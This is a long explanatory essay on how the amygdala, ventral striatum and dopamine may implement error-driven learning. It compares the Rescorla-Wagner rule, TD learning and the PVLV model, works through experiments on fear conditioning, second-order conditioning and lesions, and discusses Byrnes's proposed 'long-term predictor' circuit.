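This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule without the original's separate learning rates for cues and outcomes. Engineers call it the delta rule or least mean squares. Over many trials with small steps, it approaches the strengths that minimize the average squared gap between prediction and label, the same criterion statisticians use to fit a line to data. *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* describes this kind of update, input times error, as common in both machine learning and models of the brain.

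With λ = 1 and α = 0.2, if the noise has already reached a strength of 1 when the light is added, then V = 1, the error is 0, and the light's strength stays at 0. If both cues start from 0, the first error is 1 and each cue's strength rises to 0.2. The second error is 0.6, and each rises to 0.32. Each eventually approaches 0.5, half of the prediction.

To follow this rule, the brain needs a circuit that subtracts V from λ. *恐怖記憶の強さを制御するフィードバック機構*, Ozawa and Johansen's Japanese account of experiments they published with colleagues in 2017, describes such a circuit. Cells in the central amygdala excite the lower, or ventrolateral, PAG, which excites a region of the medulla that dampens pain signals at the spinal cord. A tone that predicts a shock activates this pathway, so the shock has less effect.

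Ozawa's team recorded from the lateral amygdala, the part of the basolateral amygdala that stores fear memories. Some cells responded less to a shock that followed a warning tone than to a shock without one. The team then used light to silence the connection from the central amygdala to the PAG while the tone and shock were on. The same cells now responded to the expected shock as strongly as to an unexpected one.

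A four-day experiment tested what this does to learning. Rats were trained with a tone and a weak shock on the first day, trained again on the third, and tested with the tone alone on the second and fourth. Freezing reached a plateau after the first session. A second session with the same weak shock did not increase it, but one with a stronger shock did. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the stronger shock raises λ above the current prediction, so learning resumes.

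When the researchers silenced the pathway during the second session, freezing rose above the plateau even though the shock was still weak. Without the subtraction, the teaching signal stayed near λ and the association kept growing. Inactivating the lateral amygdala with a drug prevented this extra learning. When the researchers instead left the pathway intact and excited the lateral amygdala at the moment of the shock, extra learning also occurred. These results come close to showing that a living brain uses the error term to learn.

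The subtraction happens before the signal reaches the amygdala, so the amygdala receives an error rather than a label in the strict sense. Byrnes considers the difference unimportant, since either signal can train the same predictor. However, the pain pathway can't be the full explanation. Ozawa and Johansen point out that expectation also limits fear learning when no pain is involved, and they suspect other feedback circuits exist.

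Some recordings fit the rule less well. *Cerebellar modulation of memory encoding in the periaqueductal grey and fear behaviour* reports cells in the ventrolateral PAG that responded when a tone ended and no shock came. Their response faded during extinction, as an error signal should. But in rats that had learned to expect the shock one second after the tone ended, the response didn't move to when the shock was due. The delay may have been too short for the rats to notice.

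Some cells in the amygdala itself respond to surprise without distinguishing good from bad. *The amygdala* links them to the Pearce-Hall model, in which surprising events attract more attention and so speed up learning. A signal like this could set how fast a synapse changes, but not whether it gets stronger or weaker.

The simplest version of the rule also fails to explain extinction, because it would return the association to 0 and leave no trace. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, note that animals usually relearn faster than they learned the first time, and that a single unexpected outcome can bring back most of an extinguished reaction. Their model has two opposing pathways, one for evidence that the outcome is coming and one for evidence that it isn't. Extinction strengthens the second pathway and leaves much of the first intact.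 Learning in the model's amygdala still follows a form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule and doesn't pass predictions back from moment to moment as TD learning does.

A critic would also pass most of these tests. Its error subtracts what it already predicted, so it too shows blocking and stops learning about a shock that it fully predicts. The experiments establish that errors drive fear learning, but not that the errors come from labels for particular reactions.

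### One signal per reaction, or one for danger

Byrnes expects the central amygdala to contain dozens of small, genetically determined groups of cells. Each group would project to its own brainstem target and get its own teaching signal back. For example, the same group might be linked to goosebumps in everyone, though each person would learn different triggers for them.

There is good evidence for separate outputs. *How the Amygdala Decides Between Freezing and Fleeing*, from Neuroscience News, describes a 2026 study in which two types of central amygdala cell in mice helped control freezing and flight as fear faded. Byrnes cites *Transcriptionally defined amygdala subpopulations play distinct roles in innate social behaviors* (Lischinsky, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a study of two groups of cells in the medial amygdala, a neighbouring region that processes social smells. The two groups come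 from different embryonic lineages, identified by the genes Foxp2 and Dbx1. They intermingle in the adult, but only 1.8 per cent of the cells carried both markers.

The Foxp2 cells are specialised for dealing with other males. In male mice that had met only their mothers and littermates, these cells responded to adult males but not to females, pups or objects. The Dbx1 cells responded to a wider range of mice, and most strongly to females. When the researchers activated the Foxp2 cells with a drug, all ten mice attacked a male intruder, compared with four of them after a saline injection. Suppressing the cells made experienced fighters attack less. Neither activating nor suppressing the Dbx1 cells changed aggression.

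This is the kind of division of labour that Byrnes predicts, but Lischinsky and colleagues didn't look for a teaching signal, and their results suggest that much of the tuning is innate. The Foxp2 cells already favoured males at 25 days of age, before puberty. A predictor that learns its triggers from scratch should have had no preference at the start. Experience increased the share of encounters with males in which the cells responded, from about 32 per cent in inexperienced mice to 55 per cent in practised fighters. However, the hypothalamus sends moderate input to both groups, which gives labels a possible route.

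Fruit flies match the whole design more closely. The mushroom body, their centre for learning about smells, is divided into compartments. Cells that represent odours run through many compartments and meet different output cells in each. About 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments, according to Marblestone's essay in *Asterisk*. The fly therefore has shared context, separate outputs and separate supervisors, much like an array of short-term predictors.

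It is less clear that each supervisor stands for one reaction. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes that most work on these neurons has examined memories of good and bad events. It also compares them with mammalian dopamine neurons that respond to reward, threat, novelty or movement, often depending on which part of the striatum they project to. Reward, threat and novelty are kinds of event, and one kind of event can call for several reactions.

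Ozawa's experiments also count against separate labels for different fear reactions. Some cells in the PAG responded to the warning tone, others to the start of freezing, and some to both. Silencing the feedback pathway during a test, when no shock came, left freezing unchanged. So the circuit seems to subtract an expected shock, not control freezing. In Neuroscience News' *The Power of Expectation Can Restrain Hyper-Emotional Memories in the Brain*, Johansen suggests that because the feedback acts so early in the pain pathway, the nervous system can send the error to many brain areas. If predictors of freezing and of a racing heart both receive that error, they will tend to learn the same triggers.

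Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that a single target can produce varied dopamine signals, so variety does not by itself show that there are separate labels. They tried to explain recordings from mice that were navigating and making decisions. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area responded to many different features of the task, but their responses to the reward itself were much more alike. Byrnes had used these recordings to support his own theory, but stopped after Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist who worked on Lee's model, persuaded him that they had another explanation.

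In this model, the brain makes a single forecast of future reward by adding up contributions from many features. Each dopamine neuron receives only some of the features and signals the error for its share. Suppose what a mouse sees on its left adds 0.5 to the forecast and its position adds 0.3. If the view on the left disappears, a neuron that receives the visual input registers a drop of 0.5, and a neuron that receives position registers no change. Both neurons are helping to train the same predictor, though an observer might conclude that they train different ones. Lee and colleagues trained an artificial network on the same task, and its errors reproduced the main patterns in the recordings.

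Later data are consistent with the model but don't settle whether it is right. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine neurons serving a part of the striatum with visual input had visual responses, as the model predicts. But the responses might instead come from the superior colliculus, which belongs to the hardwired visual system that Byrnes and Marblestone rely on. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* showed in simulation that even broad, unspecific dopamine connections could in principle deliver many separate errors. So we can't infer the number of targets from the variety of the signals or the spread of the wiring.

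A better test would be to trigger the supposed label for one reaction without making the experience any better or worse. If a cue then came to produce only that reaction, this would be strong evidence for separate labels.

### Why a reaction label is not a preference

Giving every reaction its own label would not be enough to give the amygdala a reward model. A reaction label records that the animal flinched, or should have, but not which of two outcomes was better, as a preference label would. If one predictor outputs 0.9 for flinching and another outputs 0.9 for salivating, both may be perfectly accurate, but we couldn't tell from those numbers that the second situation is better.

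The same is true of artificial networks. An engineer could train a classifier on labelled examples to detect jokes, but it would become a reward model only when the engineer used its output to score a chatbot. The engineer would still have to choose whether jokes raise or lower the score.

Marblestone's account includes such a step, since in his example a flinch also lowers the person's reward. If the brainstem has a hardwired rule that counts flinches as bad and salivation as good, it could combine the predictors' outputs into a score. The rule would then evaluate what the amygdala predicts is coming.

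In Mollick and colleagues' model, the amygdala is closer to a reward model, because it learns the value of cues from real rewards and punishments, and its output triggers dopamine bursts that can train other circuits. Byrnes instead places most of his predictor of overall goodness in the striatum.

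## The case that the ventral striatum learns as a critic

Frolov's dog salivated to a black square although food had never followed it. A predictor trained only on labels from the brainstem could not have learned this, but bootstrapping would explain it. Researchers looking for a critic in the brain therefore focus on second-order conditioning like this. They look mainly in the ventral striatum, because it receives dopamine signals that behave much like a TD error.

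The TD rule is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the label, λ, replaced by the reward plus γ times the next prediction. Jensen derives it from the squared difference between the prediction and its target, much as one derives the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The derivation treats the target as fixed, even though the target includes the learner's own estimate.

### Dopamine at the light and at the juice

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched the TD error to the firing of midbrain dopamine cells in monkeys that received juice after a light. The table shows the errors for juice worth 1 and a gamma of 0.9, once the light's value has reached 1.

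| Moment | TD error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives with no warning | 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| The light appears | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | Burst of firing |
| Juice arrives after the light | 1 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| Juice fails to arrive after the light | 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing drops below its usual rate |

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain every row except the burst at the light. It compares the outcome with the prediction once per trial, so it has no error to offer before the juice is due. In TD learning the light is good news in itself, because the forecast jumps from 0 to 1 when it appears. (Researchers still dispute whether the burst creeps back from the juice to the light, and a rival theory called ANCCR explains it without TD learning.)

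If dopamine carries the error, the values are probably stored somewhere that dopamine reaches. *Safety out of control* names the connections from the cortex to the ventral striatum as a particularly important candidate, since dopamine may change their strength. But the basolateral amygdala also receives dopamine, so the wiring alone doesn't show where the critic is.

### Critic and actor in the scanner

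Many reinforcement learning programs pair a critic with an actor, which is another name for the policy. Both learn from the critic's TD error. When things turn out better than forecast, the critic raises its forecast and the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Unlike an actor, a critic is useful even when there is no choice to make.

O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, used this difference to look for the two parts in people. Participants in a brain scanner chose between two pictures, one of which brought fruit juice 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a comparison task, a computer made the choices. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks, as expected of a critic. Activity in part of the dorsal (upper) striatum followed it only when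 the participants chose, as expected of an actor.

Juice came soon after each choice, so the experiment did not test whether people can learn about one cue from another. Ben Seymour and colleagues tested this with pain in 2004. Volunteers saw two pictures in a row and then felt a strong or weak electric shock. The first picture usually indicated which picture would come second, and the second indicated how strong the shock would be. Occasionally the sequence switched, so someone expecting a weak shock saw the picture that meant a strong one. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives no error until the shock arrives, but TD learning gives one as soon as the unexpected picture appears. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the TD error.

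That result is good evidence for chained predictions in people, but it is hard to reconcile with a single critic of reward. Activity rose when the forecast of pain got worse, whereas a critic of overall reward should have produced a negative error. The signal looks more like the error of a separate pain predictor. Scans also measure blood flow, which can't show whether a region stores a forecast or only receives an error computed elsewhere.

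Other work complicates the split between critic and actor. Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007), in *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, found that rats needed the ventral striatum to learn a skill, and needed the dorsal striatum to perform it but not to learn it. The dorsal striatum therefore didn't fit the usual role of an actor, which learns from every error, so the researchers proposed calling the ventral striatum a "director" instead of a critic.

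Prediction errors in the ventral striatum also seem to draw on more than stored values. A simple critic keeps one value for each situation and updates it only through experience. People can also plan, using what they know about which action leads where. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found signs of this planning in the striatum's prediction errors. So if the region houses a critic, the critic also receives information from circuits that represent how the world is laid out.

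### Switching off dopamine at a learned cue

The burst at the light might be the brain's prediction of juice rather than an error. After training, the error and the prediction are nearly the same size (0.9 and 1 in the example above), so they are hard to tell apart in recordings.

*Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a 2020 experiment in which Maes and colleagues silenced dopamine cells during second-order conditioning. They gave 16 rats a light-sensitive protein in the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area, so that a laser could switch the cells off. The rats first learned that a visual cue, A, meant food. The researchers then played one of two new ten-second sounds, C or D, before A, and gave no food. On trials with C, the laser silenced the dopamine cells for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before A appeared. On trials with D, the laser came on for just as long,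 but two to three minutes after A ended.

The rats later heard each sound alone. They spent less time at the food port during C than during D, so silencing dopamine at the start of A had kept C from gaining much value.

Both interpretations of the burst predict this. If the burst is an error, silencing it removes the teaching signal for C. If it is a prediction, silencing it makes A briefly seem worthless, so A can't drive learning about C.

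So the researchers also tested blocking, the effect that Kamin found with shocks. They played a new sound, X, together with A, gave food, and silenced dopamine as A began. Suppose A is worth 1:

- If the burst is the prediction, silencing it leaves a prediction of 0 when the food arrives. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the rat learns about X.
- If the burst is an error, the prediction of 1 remains in place. The error at the food is 1 − 1 = 0, and the rat learns nothing about X.

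The rats responded to X no more than to Y, a sound that also accompanied A but without the laser at that moment. They responded more to Z, a sound paired with a cue that had not predicted food. Blocking was intact, so the rats still predicted food without the burst.

The experiment's statistical evidence is weaker than its logic. The difference between C and D had a p-value of 0.03 on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. A second group of rats, which had not been through the blocking stage, showed the same effect, which supports the result. Control rats without the light-sensitive protein responded strongly to both sounds.

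Maes's team tested C and D with the laser off. This matters because dopamine may also affect behaviour directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* compares TD models with experiments that raised or lowered dopamine, and argues that the burst at a cue helps to drive the animal's response as well as its learning. If the rats had been tested with dopamine silenced, a weak response to C might have meant only that they were less inclined to act.

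### An error in predicting what?

Maes's experiment supports bootstrapping because the rats learned about one cue from a dopamine burst that another, already learned cue set off, with no food present. As Maes's team acknowledged, it doesn't show that animals learn about reward from the burst. They noted that the same dopamine cells are needed in sensory preconditioning, where an animal learns to connect two neutral cues before either has been paired with anything good.

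*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* challenges this view more directly. In three experiments, researchers used light to activate dopamine cells while rats learned which events followed which, with and without reward. The rats connected the earlier cues with the events that came next, but the cues gained no value of their own. A critic's error should have added value to them directly.

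This is evidence against a critic of reward, but not necessarily against TD learning. An error in predicting a tone could train a forecast of tones, much like the forecast of goosebumps. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, are more confident that dopamine bursts are TD errors for reward, and cite several other experiments that used light to control dopamine cells. They add that the cells account for the animal's uncertainty about its situation. If the animal thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its situation is worth 1 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth 0, the error is calculated from a value of 0.7.

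An older experiment raises the same question about fear. In 1972, Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla taught rats to fear one cue by following it with a shock, and then to fear a second cue by following it with the first. They then presented the first cue alone until the rats stopped fearing it, but the rats still feared the second cue.

TD learning predicts this. Suppose the second cue has reached a fear value of 0.45. Showing the first cue alone lowers that cue's value to 0, but the second cue's value stays at 0.45 because the second cue is absent. Its value starts to fall only when it appears again, followed by the now harmless first cue, which produces an error of 0.9 × 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. The result counts against the idea that the rat reasons forward during the test, from second cue to first cue to shock, because showing the first cue alone had already broken that chain.

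But a circuit that doesn't represent value could do the same. The second cue was present just before the first cue made the rats afraid, so they might have linked the second cue directly to the fear reaction. Rizley and Rescorla's result shows that the rats associated something with the second cue, but it could have been a prediction of harm or a tendency to freeze.

### A rival without chained predictions

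The main alternative to TD learning is PVLV, short for "primary value, learned value". This is the model whose newest version, by Mollick and colleagues, has separate pathways for acquiring and extinguishing a reaction. It explains the burst at the light and the missing burst at the juice with two different circuits. *Timing and expectation of reward* describes the wiring in the versions of 2007 and 2010:

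- When food arrives, the lateral hypothalamus excites the dopamine cells.
- Cells in the nucleus accumbens learn to predict the food and inhibit the dopamine cells, which cancels the burst.
- The central amygdala learns which cues come before food, and excites the dopamine cells when one of those cues appears.

Let r be the food's reward, PV the accumbens's prediction of it, and LV the value that the amygdala gives to the cue. The core learning rules are both forms of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with x again marking whether a cue is active:

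change in PV weight = α₁(r − PV)x

change in LV weight = α₂(r − LV)x, only when food arrives or was due

Neither rule uses the next moment's prediction. The amygdala can still learn about a cue that came several seconds before a reward because the brain keeps a representation of the cue active until the reward comes. The amygdala's rule switches off between rewards because, if it ran when the light appeared, the amygdala would learn from the absence of juice at that moment that the light was worthless.

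When food is present or due, the dopamine signal is r − PV, the reward received minus the ventral striatum's prediction of it. When a cue appears, the signal is roughly LV, the amygdala's prediction. A trained animal therefore shows a dopamine burst at the light and none at the juice, as Schultz found, although neither circuit has learned from its own later predictions. On this account, the ventral striatum isn't a critic, because it learns to predict the primary reward from labels that the hypothalamus supplies. The amygdala does much the same for cues.

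PVLV's best evidence comes from the speed of learning. In simple TD learning, the light's value, V, determines both bursts. The burst at the juice is 1 − V and the burst at the light is 0.9V, so one must grow as the other shrinks. PVLV has two learning rates, so the bursts can change at different speeds. With α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.1, after three trials the burst at the juice has fallen to 0.125 and the burst at the light has risen to 0.27. In TD learning with a rate of 0.5, the burst at the light would be 0.79 by then.

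*Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports a mismatch of this kind in mice that learned which smells came before a reward. In the ventral striatum, the dopamine response to the expected reward shrank within a single session, as the mice began to lick in anticipation, but the response to the smells took weeks to develop. Byrnes, in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, describes a mismatch in the opposite order, with the response to the cue appearing faster than the response to the juice fades. Either order is a problem for simple TD learning. PVLV can fit both by adjusting its two rates, so neither order tests it very strongly.

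Second-order conditioning is harder for PVLV to explain. The amygdala's learning rule runs only when food arrives or was due, so by itself it can't produce learning about the black square, and the model needs another mechanism. Its designers see this as an advantage, citing evidence that first-order and second-order conditioning depend on different parts of the brain, which would be strange if a single TD process produced both.

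Given such a mechanism, PVLV could also explain Maes's results. Silencing the burst at A would remove the signal that drives learning about C. Blocking would still occur because the accumbens's prediction of the food doesn't depend on the burst. So Maes's experiment supports the idea that bursts at learned cues can drive learning, but does not favour TD learning over PVLV.

Timing is a weakness of the earlier versions. In these, the accumbens cancels the burst at the right moment using a signal that begins at the cue and ramps up until the food is due. *Timing and expectation of reward* objects that the model doesn't explain how the ramp adjusts to different delays. The ramp would also partly cancel the burst when food came early, even though early food is a surprise.

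### Damage to each region

PVLV gives the amygdala and ventral striatum different roles, while a simple actor-critic account gives the amygdala none. Costa, Dal Monte and colleagues (2016), in *Amygdala and Ventral Striatum Make Distinct Contributions to Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two regions by destroying cells in one or the other. Four macaques had damage to the amygdala on both sides, three had damage to the ventral striatum, and four had no surgery.

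The monkeys chose between two pictures by looking at one of them, and sometimes received apple juice. Each pair was used for 80 trials, and the better and worse pictures swapped roles somewhere between trials 30 and 50. In the noisy version of the task, the better picture paid off 80, 70 or 60 per cent of the time, and the worse picture paid off on the remaining 20, 30 or 40 per cent. In the reliable version, which all the monkeys did later, the better picture always paid off and the worse one never did.

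Both groups with damage made worse choices than the healthy monkeys in both versions, and the monkeys with amygdala damage did worst. Costa and colleagues then fitted the choices with a learning model that had one learning rate for rewarded choices, another for unrewarded ones, and a number for how consistently a monkey picked the option it valued more.

Amygdala damage slowed learning in both versions. Ventral striatum damage slowed learning from rewards only in the noisy version. In the reliable version, monkeys with ventral striatum damage learned at a normal rate but chose too fast. When the researchers compared only choices made at similar speeds, these monkeys' accuracy was no different from that of healthy monkeys. In the noisy version, the deficit remained after matching for speed.

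A critic is most useful when outcomes are noisy. If a picture always brings juice, the monkey can identify it from one sip and only has to remember the last outcome. But the monkey has to average over many trials if the picture brings juice only 60 per cent of the time, and slowly adjusting values is a good way to do that. So the results fit the idea that the ventral striatum keeps running averages of reward. They also help to explain why earlier experiments, which used reliable rewards, found that animals could learn without the ventral striatum.

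These results don't show that the ventral striatum bootstraps. Juice followed each choice almost at once, with no chain of cues, so a Rescorla-Wagner learner could learn the whole task. They also don't show that the ventral striatum's learning depends on dopamine. In earlier work with healthy monkeys on the same noisy task, Costa and colleagues found that neither levodopa, which boosts dopamine, nor haloperidol, which blocks it, changed learning rates compared with saline.

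The amygdala results have another possible explanation. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* distinguishes surprises caused by chance from those caused by a real change in the world. An animal should learn much more from a real change than from chance. In the model, damage to the amygdala makes the animal attribute surprises to chance, so it is slow to react when the pictures swap roles. This would impair performance most when rewards are reliable, because a swap is then most surprising. On this view, the amygdala helps set the speed of learning, and the monkeys' poor performance need not mean they had lost a store of values.

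Which injury does more harm also depends on the task. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* compares monkeys with the same two kinds of damage. When only the identity of the picture mattered, the monkeys with amygdala damage chose the better option 58 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points less often than those with ventral striatum damage. In a second task, the picture mattered in some blocks of trials and its location in others. In the blocks where the picture mattered, the monkeys with amygdala damage did about 10 points better than those with ventral striatum damage. This reversal would not occur if one region were simply the main store of picture values and the other a helper.

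### How much applies to the amygdala

The evidence for TD errors comes mostly from dopamine cells and the ventral striatum, and mostly from experiments with rewards. Some of it could also apply to the amygdala. Maes's laser silenced cells in the midbrain, not just their connections to one region, so it may have cut off a teaching signal to the amygdala as well as to the ventral striatum. We can't tell from the experiment which of the two regions had to learn about C.

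Recordings show that amygdala cells track whether a cue is good or bad. Joseph Paton and colleagues found separate groups of cells in monkeys for cues that came before juice and cues that came before an unpleasant puff of air. When the researchers swapped the cues' meanings, many of the cells changed their responses. Both a critic and a predictor trained on labels from the juice and the air puff would update this way.

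Costa and colleagues suggest that the amygdala influences choices through its connections to the ventral striatum and the dopamine cells. This resembles the amygdala's role in PVLV.

For fear, the strongest hint of bootstrapping in the amygdala is still behavioural. Rizley and Rescorla's rats learned to fear a cue that was never followed by shock, only by another cue they already feared, and fear memories form in the lateral amygdala. The pain pathway that Ozawa and Johansen studied can't have supplied the teaching signal on those trials, because there was no pain. The signal may have been a forecast of harm, as in a critic, or it may have been the learned fear reaction to the other cue. In the second case, the amygdala could have bootstrapped without forecasting reward.

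## A circuit that switches between labels and its own predictions

Rizley and Rescorla's rats may have learned to fear the second cue from their own fear of the first. Byrnes has proposed a circuit that would learn this way. It consists of the short-term predictor behind the golfer's flinch and a hardwired switch in the brainstem that selects the predictor's teaching signal. When the brainstem has direct evidence about what is happening, it sends the predictor a label. Otherwise, it sends back the predictor's own output.

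Byrnes calls the whole circuit a long-term predictor. He argues that it can anticipate events minutes or hours away, even though the predictor inside it learns to match a signal only a fraction of a second ahead. In July 2024, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* described the circuit as closely related to TD learning. Byrnes revised the account in January, May and June 2026, and now calls it a hybrid of TD learning and supervised learning.

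### The switch

His main example is digestive enzymes, which break down food. An animal digests faster if it starts making them before it eats. (Byrnes says he knows nothing about digestive enzymes and uses them only as a toy example.) The predictor receives context, such as what the animal sees and plans, and outputs a rate of enzyme production. It learns to match the teaching signal that arrives 0.3 seconds later. A hardwired circuit sets the switch by three rules:

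1. By default, the brainstem defers. The body makes enzymes at the rate the predictor outputs, and the same output returns to the predictor as its teaching signal.
2. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the brainstem overrides the predictor. It orders more enzymes and sends that order to the predictor as a label.
3. If the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the brainstem overrides the predictor with an order to stop.

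Let R be the brainstem's own signal and V(next) the predictor's output 0.3 seconds later. Then:

teaching signal = m × R + (1 − m) × V(next)

Here m is 1 during override and 0 during deferral. Byrnes suspects that a real brain would use a weighted average, with m between 0 and 1, but the all-or-nothing switch is easier to follow.

### Two kinds of learning in one circuit

Suppose a woman walks to a restaurant (context 1), sits down at a table (context 2), and starts to eat. Her predictor outputs 0.2 in context 1 and 0.6 in context 2. When food reaches her mouth, the brainstem overrides the predictor with a signal of 1. For simplicity, each context is a single step and the learning rate is 0.5.

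The teaching signal for context 2 is the override, so the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the output rises to 0.8. This is supervised learning, because the label came from food in the mouth and would have been 1 whatever the predictor's output.

No food was present when she moved from context 1 to context 2, so the brainstem was deferring to the predictor. The teaching signal for context 1 is therefore the predictor's later output, 0.6. The error is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the output for context 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.4. This is TD learning with no reward at that step and a gamma of 1.

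| Meals so far | Output in context 1 | Output in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| After many | 1 | 1 |

If the predictor learned only from overrides, its output in context 1 would have stayed at 0.2. Both outputs end at 1 because Byrnes leaves discounting out of the toy model, so the predicted value of a meal is the same on the street as at the table.

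If the override were 1 half the time and 0 half the time, the outputs would settle around the average, 0.5. Evolution could shift that balance. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4: The short-term predictor*, Byrnes points out that a predictor can learn at different rates from outputs that were too low and outputs that were too high. If it learned three times as fast from the low ones, it would settle at 0.75. That would suit a flinch, since flinching needlessly does much less harm than getting hit in the face by a ball.

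But when the context doesn't change, the predictor learns only from overrides. Byrnes imagines an ancient worm-like creature digging in the seabed for many minutes, with the same sensations and the same plan throughout. If its predictor outputs 0.2, the teaching signal during deferral is also 0.2. The error is 0, so the predictor learns nothing, however long the creature digs. When the creature finds food, the brainstem overrides the teaching signal with 1. The error is then 0.8, and the predictor's output for digging rises to 0.6.

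If the context doesn't change, the loop will therefore sustain a mistaken reaction until the brainstem intervenes. Byrnes uses this to explain how a boy lost his fear of heights by standing on a ladder until his panic stopped.

### Why it predicts far ahead

Eli Tyre, whose criticism prompted the January 2026 rewrite, couldn't see why this circuit was a long-term predictor, since the predictor inside it learns to anticipate a signal by only 0.3 seconds. Tyre wondered whether the prediction moved earlier with each experience, to 0.3 seconds before the meal after one experience, 0.6 seconds before it after two, and so on.

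Byrnes replied that TD learning can work like this but that animals usually learn much faster. He explained this using the digging creature, whose predictor computes its output from the context. The context was the same four minutes before the food as it was 0.3 seconds before, so an override that raises the output for one time must also raise it for the other.

In real life the whole context is never so constant, but part of it can be. The idea "I'm getting lunch" may stay active in someone's mind from when they board a bus until they bite into a sandwich. The predictor can connect that idea with enzymes after a single lunch. Byrnes uses this to explain how someone can plan a holiday a month ahead. A month contains nearly ten million steps of 0.3 seconds, so a predictor that learned only one step further back with each holiday would need millions of holidays.

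Tyre also raised a harder case. Suppose an override comes at step 10, and the first clue to its timing appears at step 8. There is a reason for the predictor's output to change at step 8, but during deferral any steady output seems correct. Why shouldn't the predictor output something arbitrary before step 8?

A change in the output itself produces an error. If the output is 0.3 through step 7 and jumps to 1 at step 8, the teaching signal for step 7 is 1 and its error is 0.7. Learning raises the output at step 7, which then produces an error at step 6. With enough repetition, the only outputs that produce no error on average are those that already match the expected override. The circuit can therefore learn to predict far ahead in one step through a lasting idea, but it needs many repetitions to do so through a chain of changing contexts.

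### When the reaction is the label

Frolov's experiment, in which a dog learned about a black square from a metronome, seemed to require bootstrapping. But a predictor can bootstrap without special machinery.

Suppose the teaching signal measures how much the dog is salivating, and the dog has already learned to salivate to the metronome. When the square appears and the metronome then starts, the predictor fires, the brainstem follows the predictor's output, and the dog salivates. Because salivation followed the square, the predictor learns to respond to the square too. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the predictor caused the reaction that served as its label.

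If the label λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule is the size of the reaction, food determines λ when it is in the mouth. When there is no food, the predictor's output determines the reaction, so λ equals V(next) and the rule becomes the TD rule with a reward of 0 and a gamma of 1. If the output for the metronome is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first pairing of the square with the metronome raises the output for the square from 0 to 0.5. A critic with a gamma of 0.9 would raise it to 0.45.

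A supervised predictor learns nothing about the square if its label records an event, such as food on the tongue, but learns about it much as a critic would if the label records the reaction. Second-order conditioning is therefore evidence against labels that record only events, but it can't distinguish a critic from a predictor trained on reactions. Maes's experiment can't distinguish them either if, as Byrnes proposes, dopamine carries the teaching signal to his predictors, because silencing dopamine at the learned cue would remove that signal just as it would remove a critic's error.

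An experimenter could try to separate the two by suppressing salivation while the metronome plays. If the dog still learned about the square, the reaction could not have been the label. Numbing the salivary glands wouldn't be enough, because the label might be a signal of the brainstem's command to salivate, not of the saliva produced. The experimenter would have to block that command without disturbing any prediction of food the dog has.

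### Predictions that change what happens

The order to stop making enzymes isn't strictly a label. Its content is fixed, but the brainstem sends it only if the body has been making enzymes for a long time without food, which depends partly on the predictor's earlier outputs.

A commenter argued that the predictor therefore doesn't predict the next override. An hour after a meal, a low output is correct because the animal doesn't need enzymes. If the output stays low, there will be no order to stop, so the next override will probably be an order to make more when dinner arrives. A predictor of the next override should have a high output all afternoon.

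Byrnes replied that we should look at where the learning settles. Take a scale from 0 to 10, where an order to stop is 0 and an order to make more is 10, and suppose the context is always the same:

- At an output of 2, the override is 0 in 90 per cent of cases and 10 in the rest. The average is 1, so the output falls.
- At 1.8, the override is 0 in 85 per cent of cases. The average is 1.5, so the output falls further.
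- At 1.7, the override is 0 in 83 per cent of cases. The average is 1.7, so the output stays where it is.

The output then equals the average override, even though the output helps determine which override comes. Byrnes conceded that "prediction" usually suggests a passive forecast of an outside event, and that his text hadn't made this clear.

His numbers don't fully resolve the commenter's example, in which the context changes. An animal that knows dinner is hours away can distinguish the afternoon from dinner time. As one context leads to the next, deferral keeps pulling the afternoon output up toward the dinner output, while orders to stop push it down. The animal might make some enzymes much too early. Discounting would help, because an event several hours away would have little effect on the present output.

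### Could the loop oscillate?

*All of TLW's Comments + Replies* includes an exchange about whether the circuit is stable. During deferral, a predictor with a delay of 0.3 seconds makes no error if its output now equals its output 0.3 seconds later. Both a constant output and any wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds meet this condition. If such a wave started, there would be no error signal to correct it. TLW suggested that epileptic seizures might be a breakdown of this kind.

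Byrnes agreed that the wave would have zero error but doubted that it would occur. The predictor's output depends on its context and its connection strengths, so if the context is constant, the output can change only when the connection strengths do. Byrnes expects them to change over several seconds, too slowly to sustain a wave with a period of 0.3 seconds.

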